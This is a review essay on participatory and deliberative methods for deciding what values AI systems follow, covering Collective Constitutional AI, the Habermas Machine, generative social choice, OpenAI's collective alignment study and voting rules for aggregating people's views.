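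Preference data leave out people's reasons, which are needed to find shared standards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) gives the example of two communities, one that ranks free speech above content moderation and one that does the reverse. The first may value free speech because it helps people find the truth, and the second may want limits because harmful speech threatens people's safety. The rankings alone look like a difference in taste, but people can debate each of these reasons, and a policy might respect both.

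The main drawback of mediation is that it is slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and others affected went through many rounds of consultation and settled on a scoring formula that weighs ten variables, so mediation is compatible with numerical scores. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years. Much recent work therefore tries to make mediation faster, usually with language models.

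### Fair principles and negotiated norms

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. People disagree too much about morality, and a developer who picked one theory would impose it on everyone else. Gabriel also argues that more data on people's behaviour cannot settle the matter, because people can be mistaken about what is right and someone would still have to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from.

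Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow standards that suit its social role and that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated. A tutoring program and a legal assistant would then follow different norms, much as teachers and lawyers do.

The proposal makes agreement easier in two ways, though the stakeholders may still never agree. First, people have to agree only on how a system should behave in its role, and they can do so for different reasons. A devout Catholic and an atheist could both accept that a medical assistant should describe every lawful treatment and not preach. Second, different systems can follow different standards, so fewer questions need an answer that suits everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect such norms to bring mutual benefit and limit harm even though people's values differ.

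Mediation works well for specialised systems but less well for a general chatbot that millions of people use for many purposes. It also doesn't settle what happens while people still disagree. If the company's current policy stays in force, anyone who likes that policy can keep it by rejecting every compromise. If the company must wait for unanimous consent, any participant can block the system. Negotiators therefore need a fallback, usually a vote.

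### Writing a constitution by public vote

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to help write the principles for a chatbot. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds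 that the model had no means of doing so.

Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, and here it found two, with roughly two thirds and one third of the participants. The researchers scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score, called group-aware consensus, had to be at least about 0.723. If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.74 and passes. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group support it, it scores 0.67 and fails, even though about 86% of all participants still agree with it. The rule therefore protects the smaller group, but the result also depends on how many groups the software finds. With three groups and 86% support in each, the score would be 0.64 and the statement would fail.

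The researchers set the cutoff so that the public constitution had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction for comparing answers. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two performed about equally in mathematics and language. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence and the other refused to answer. On political opinion questions, though, the public model's answers matched those of every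 political group slightly less well, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

Because everything else in training was the same, the experiment is good evidence that a text written by the public can change a model's behaviour. But the process was a limited form of mediation, because participants could respond to one another's statements only by voting on them or submitting new ones.

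### Drafting a statement that a group can share

Language models can also work with people's reasons directly. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, small groups, usually of five, went through these steps:

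1. Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects drafts to show the group.
5. The group members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
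6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the group ranks those too.
7. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time, depending on the experiment. They also preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, but the mediators were other participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals.

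People's views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, and this gap grew by about 8 percentage points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average effect equals about one such change in every five discussions. In one experiment, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. But participants reported no change in their own view in 60% of discussions.

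In another experiment, people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not rise. The researchers infer that mediation, rather than mere exposure to other views, increases agreement. The people in this experiment could not reply to one another either, so it does not show that the machine works better than a conversation. Views also converged after human mediators' statements in the rounds where those beat the machine's, so the procedure may matter more than the software.

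The researchers also checked whether minority opinions were underrepresented in the statements. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. Opinions still shifted towards the majority more often (in 29 to 32% of the divided discussions) than towards the minority (in 20 to 26%).

Participants never met or saw one another's paragraphs. Tessler and colleagues argue that this spares people the pressure to conform, but they accept that it does less to build trust and empathy. Keeping participants apart also gives the machine a lot of control over the exchange, because one person's reason reaches the others only if it appears in one of its drafts.

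Critics also question the goal of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built for this goal may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Someone who keeps dissenting for a good reason contributes to a debate even though they make consensus harder to reach. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it describes the debate fairly.

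### Several statements instead of one

Generative social choice aims for several statements instead of a single shared one. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion policy and used a language model to condense the answers into five statements, each meant to represent 20 people.

The process prompts the model for the statement that would best suit 20 of the people, measured by how much the least satisfied of the 20 likes it. It assigns the statement to those 20, then repeats this with the remaining people until everyone has a statement. The model also predicts how well any statement would suit any person.

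If the model's answers are perfect, the result passes a test called balanced justified representation. The result fails this test if a group of at least 20 people all rate some statement at a level $\vartheta$ or higher, but each of them received a statement they rate below $\vartheta$. This can't happen because the whole group was still waiting when its first members received a statement, so the process could have chosen the group's own statement. It would have chosen a different one only if all 20 recipients rated it at $\vartheta$ or higher, so either way those first members received a statement they rate at least that highly. The guarantee is modest, since one satisfied member in each such group is enough to pass the test.

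In a second survey of 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the method to cases where the model's predictions contain errors. It also limits the statements' total length instead of fixing their number, so that a view held by 90% of people gets about 90% of the words. On drug reviews and an online discussion about improving a city, the new system beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

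A list of this kind records people's positions without requiring anyone to change theirs. It could be a useful start to a negotiation, but a developer who receives five conflicting statements about how a chatbot should behave still has to decide what to do.

### Public input with a company's review

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI chose because the best response was debatable. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their rankings.

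A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI admits that its earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the Spec, so part of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text.

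OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed amendments. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against participants' written explanations. The researcher's method caught subtler points, such as how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but it would be slow with more participants. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

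Participants gave their reasons to OpenAI, not to one another. In Coyne's terms, they supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI was cautious partly because people judged each prompt separately and may not have considered wider effects, such as mass political persuasion. That is a fair concern about the data, but a company could equally respond by explaining the risk to participants and asking them again. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them.

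### Agents that stand in for people

Even with a fast mediator, participants have to read drafts, write critiques and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on their attention as the main limit on AI mediation and explores delegating the discussion to AI representatives.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviews a person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while a separate agent drafts the policy. In early trials with simulated people, the task was to draft rules for governing swarms of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a budget between four priorities instead, which made conflict unavoidable.

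One measure of a person's influence is the overlap between the budget that person wanted and the final one. Someone who wants a 40–30–20–10 split and gets 25–25–25–25 has an overlap of 80%. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence by this measure if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if they spoke later. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Stating a preference in numbers also helped, but honest numbers helped more than exaggerated ones. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, could therefore gain more say without having better arguments.

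The researchers then asked 746 people to compare three processes. People could join the discussion themselves, send an agent, or give their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second and closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single system and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But the people who took part themselves were talking to four AI agents, so the study does not compare agents with discussion among humans. People also changed their views more when they took part than when an agent did so for them. Delegation thus saves time but gives people less of the chance to reconsider their own positions that mediation is meant to provide.

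### Where voting returns

All these procedures count something after the discussion ends. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, state that turning many people's wills into one decision requires an aggregation function, but they take no position on which one is right.

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares each pair of drafts by majority vote and also counts indirect wins, where X beats Z because X beats Y and Y beats Z. The strength of a chain of wins is the smallest number of votes for any win in it. The winner is the draft whose strongest chain against each rival is stronger than the rival's strongest chain back. In the earlier group of 23 people, A beat B with 12 votes, B beat C with 13, and C beat A with 15. B's chain against A, through C, has a strength of 13, compared with A's 12 against B. B's direct win over C also has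 a strength of 13, compared with 12 for C's chain against B through A. B therefore wins, whereas the Borda rule would choose C. The Schulze method is also immune to clones, so near-identical drafts don't split the vote.

An earlier version of the system added up people's predicted satisfaction or looked only at the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues prefer voting because it avoids comparing strength of feeling between people and gives people less reason to exaggerate. They found that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's approval of the statements. But a reward model predicts the votes in that election. If its predictions are less accurate for some people, for example because they write in a dialect, the election represents those people less well. The group later votes for itself, but only on drafts that survived the simulated election.

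Constitutions need a voting rule too. Suppose 100 people choose ten principles from a list of twenty. Sixty support the first ten and reject the rest, and the other forty do the opposite. If the most popular principles win, the majority gets all ten places. A proportional rule gives six places to the majority and four to the minority. Group-aware consensus, if it treats the two camps as groups, gives every principle a score of zero and leaves the constitution empty. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule, but the group-aware consensus it uses is much stricter, as this example shows. It favours principles that nearly everyone already accepts, so it may leave out the disputed questions on which a chatbot most needs guidance.

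Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that voting theory can help with such choices throughout a system's development. They point out that collective decisions arise long before anyone compares two answers, including whether to build the system at all, which data to collect, who should label them, and how to trade accuracy against safety or cost. They connect these decisions to problems that voting theorists already study, such as electing a committee, dividing a fixed total, and finding the truth from fallible judgements. Choosing ten principles is like electing a committee, so a developer could apply existing tests of whether each large group gets its share of the principles.

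The paper proposes a framework and does not test any procedure. It accepts that most people would need some deliberation to form views on technical choices, and that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages. It suggests a deliberative council with expert advisers could set those weights. The council would need its own voting rule, but it could at least publish and defend that rule.

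The discursive dilemma shows that principles chosen separately can be inconsistent with one another, even under a good selection rule. Participants could address this by voting on whole drafts of a constitution, which the Habermas Machine's procedure would allow.

### From an agreed text to a reward

After people agree on a constitution, the developer still has to train the chatbot to follow it. In Constitutional AI, the developer fits the reward model to a language model's comparisons instead of annotators'. Suppose ten principles apply to a pair of answers, six favour the first and four the second, and the language model applies one at random each time. It then picks the first answer 60% of the time, and the reward model learns the same lead as if the principles were ten annotators and six had preferred that answer.

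An idea that appears in several principles counts several times, so Huang and colleagues merged similar statements, whereas Anthropic's own constitution at the time used the word "harmless" six times. The researchers did not ask participants which principle should prevail when two conflict, leaving that to the model, though they note that such trade-offs need much more human input.

The words also need interpreting, which gives whoever applies them a good deal of discretion. Edelman and colleagues warn that models can apply a written rule in ways the people who wrote it would reject, as when an automated moderator bans members of a minority for using a slur that their group has reclaimed. They propose that systems represent what a value is for and how it relates to other values, but acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

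It is also hard to tell whether training has worked. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows each principle. Huang and colleagues found that their public model tended to agree with its principles when asked about them, but a model can endorse a rule and still break it. A developer could test this better by showing participants the trained model's answers and asking whether these are what they meant. The Habermas Machine already includes a similar step, in which participants critique its statements.

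### Agreement on unjust terms

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to negotiated norms for a different reason. Parties with bad values may agree on bad norms, which the procedure then legitimizes. Where people consider bribery normal, local negotiators might well want an assistant that helps arrange bribes.

Kazeev and Phan would instead set minimum standards that no agreement can lower. Under their proposal, AI systems should aim to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. They chose these standards partly because developers can check them against something other than people's approval, such as whether a forecast turns out right or a business plan succeeds. Beyond these minimums, people could still decide matters of style and reasonable trade-offs between values.

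The systems described here do face this danger. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine may produce a harmful statement if people put in harmful opinions, and they screened their questions to reduce the risk. The objection is weaker against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, because they want all relevant stakeholders to agree. People who cannot afford bribes are stakeholders too, and they could refuse. The objection is harder to answer when the victims are too weak to refuse and accept unfair terms because the alternative is worse.

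A floor protects such people only if it covers what threatens them, and someone has to decide what it covers. Lawfulness is a doubtful choice because some laws are unjust. Kazeev and Phan reply that they mean predictable, impartial rules and do not endorse every statute. Even so, people will dispute what the floor means in particular cases, as they do with a constitution. The two ideas can work together if negotiators respect the floor but can publicly challenge where it is set.

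### Who sets the agenda and who takes part

Organisers influence the result before anyone votes. Huang and colleagues list many of their decisions, including whom to recruit, which statements to remove and how many principles to keep. OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions on amendments. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model wrote the questions and the researchers vetted them. Only the Polis participants could add items to the agenda, and the researchers removed about three quarters of their submissions, many of which were duplicates or unusable.

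Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users who had given feedback and analysed ChatGPT's feedback buttons. They found that the buttons encourage quick individual ratings of performance and discourage discussion between users. They see some promise in group deliberation but doubt that discussing rules for a model's answers would change the balance of power between the public and companies. People who can discuss only how a chatbot should respond have no say in what companies build it for. Bachmann and colleagues list the decision to build a system as the first collective decision, but none of the experiments here offered participants that choice.

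A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share of a population that holds an opinion to within about three percentage points, however large the population is. But a community that makes up 0.5% of the population would have only about five members in the sample, too few to show the range of views within it. Real samples are also not random. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and Huang and colleagues recruited only Americans.

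Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement written to please thousands of people would be short and bland, and that nobody could check whether it reflected what participants wrote. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results, first within ten clusters of ten tables and then across the clusters. People could inspect the statement at every stage. But if a simple majority prevailed each time, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Each stage would therefore have to carry minority views forward.

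Successful mediation also makes participants less typical of everyone else. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people selected to match the British population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75% after three sessions with the Habermas Machine. A developer who wants to reflect current public opinion would use the 60% figure. The 75% figure is a better guide to what people think once they have considered other views, although this assembly heard no experts. People outside the assembly have not heard the arguments that changed participants' minds, and may reasonably ask why the result should bind them. Publishing those arguments with the standard would give outsiders a chance to be persuaded or to point out what the assembly missed.
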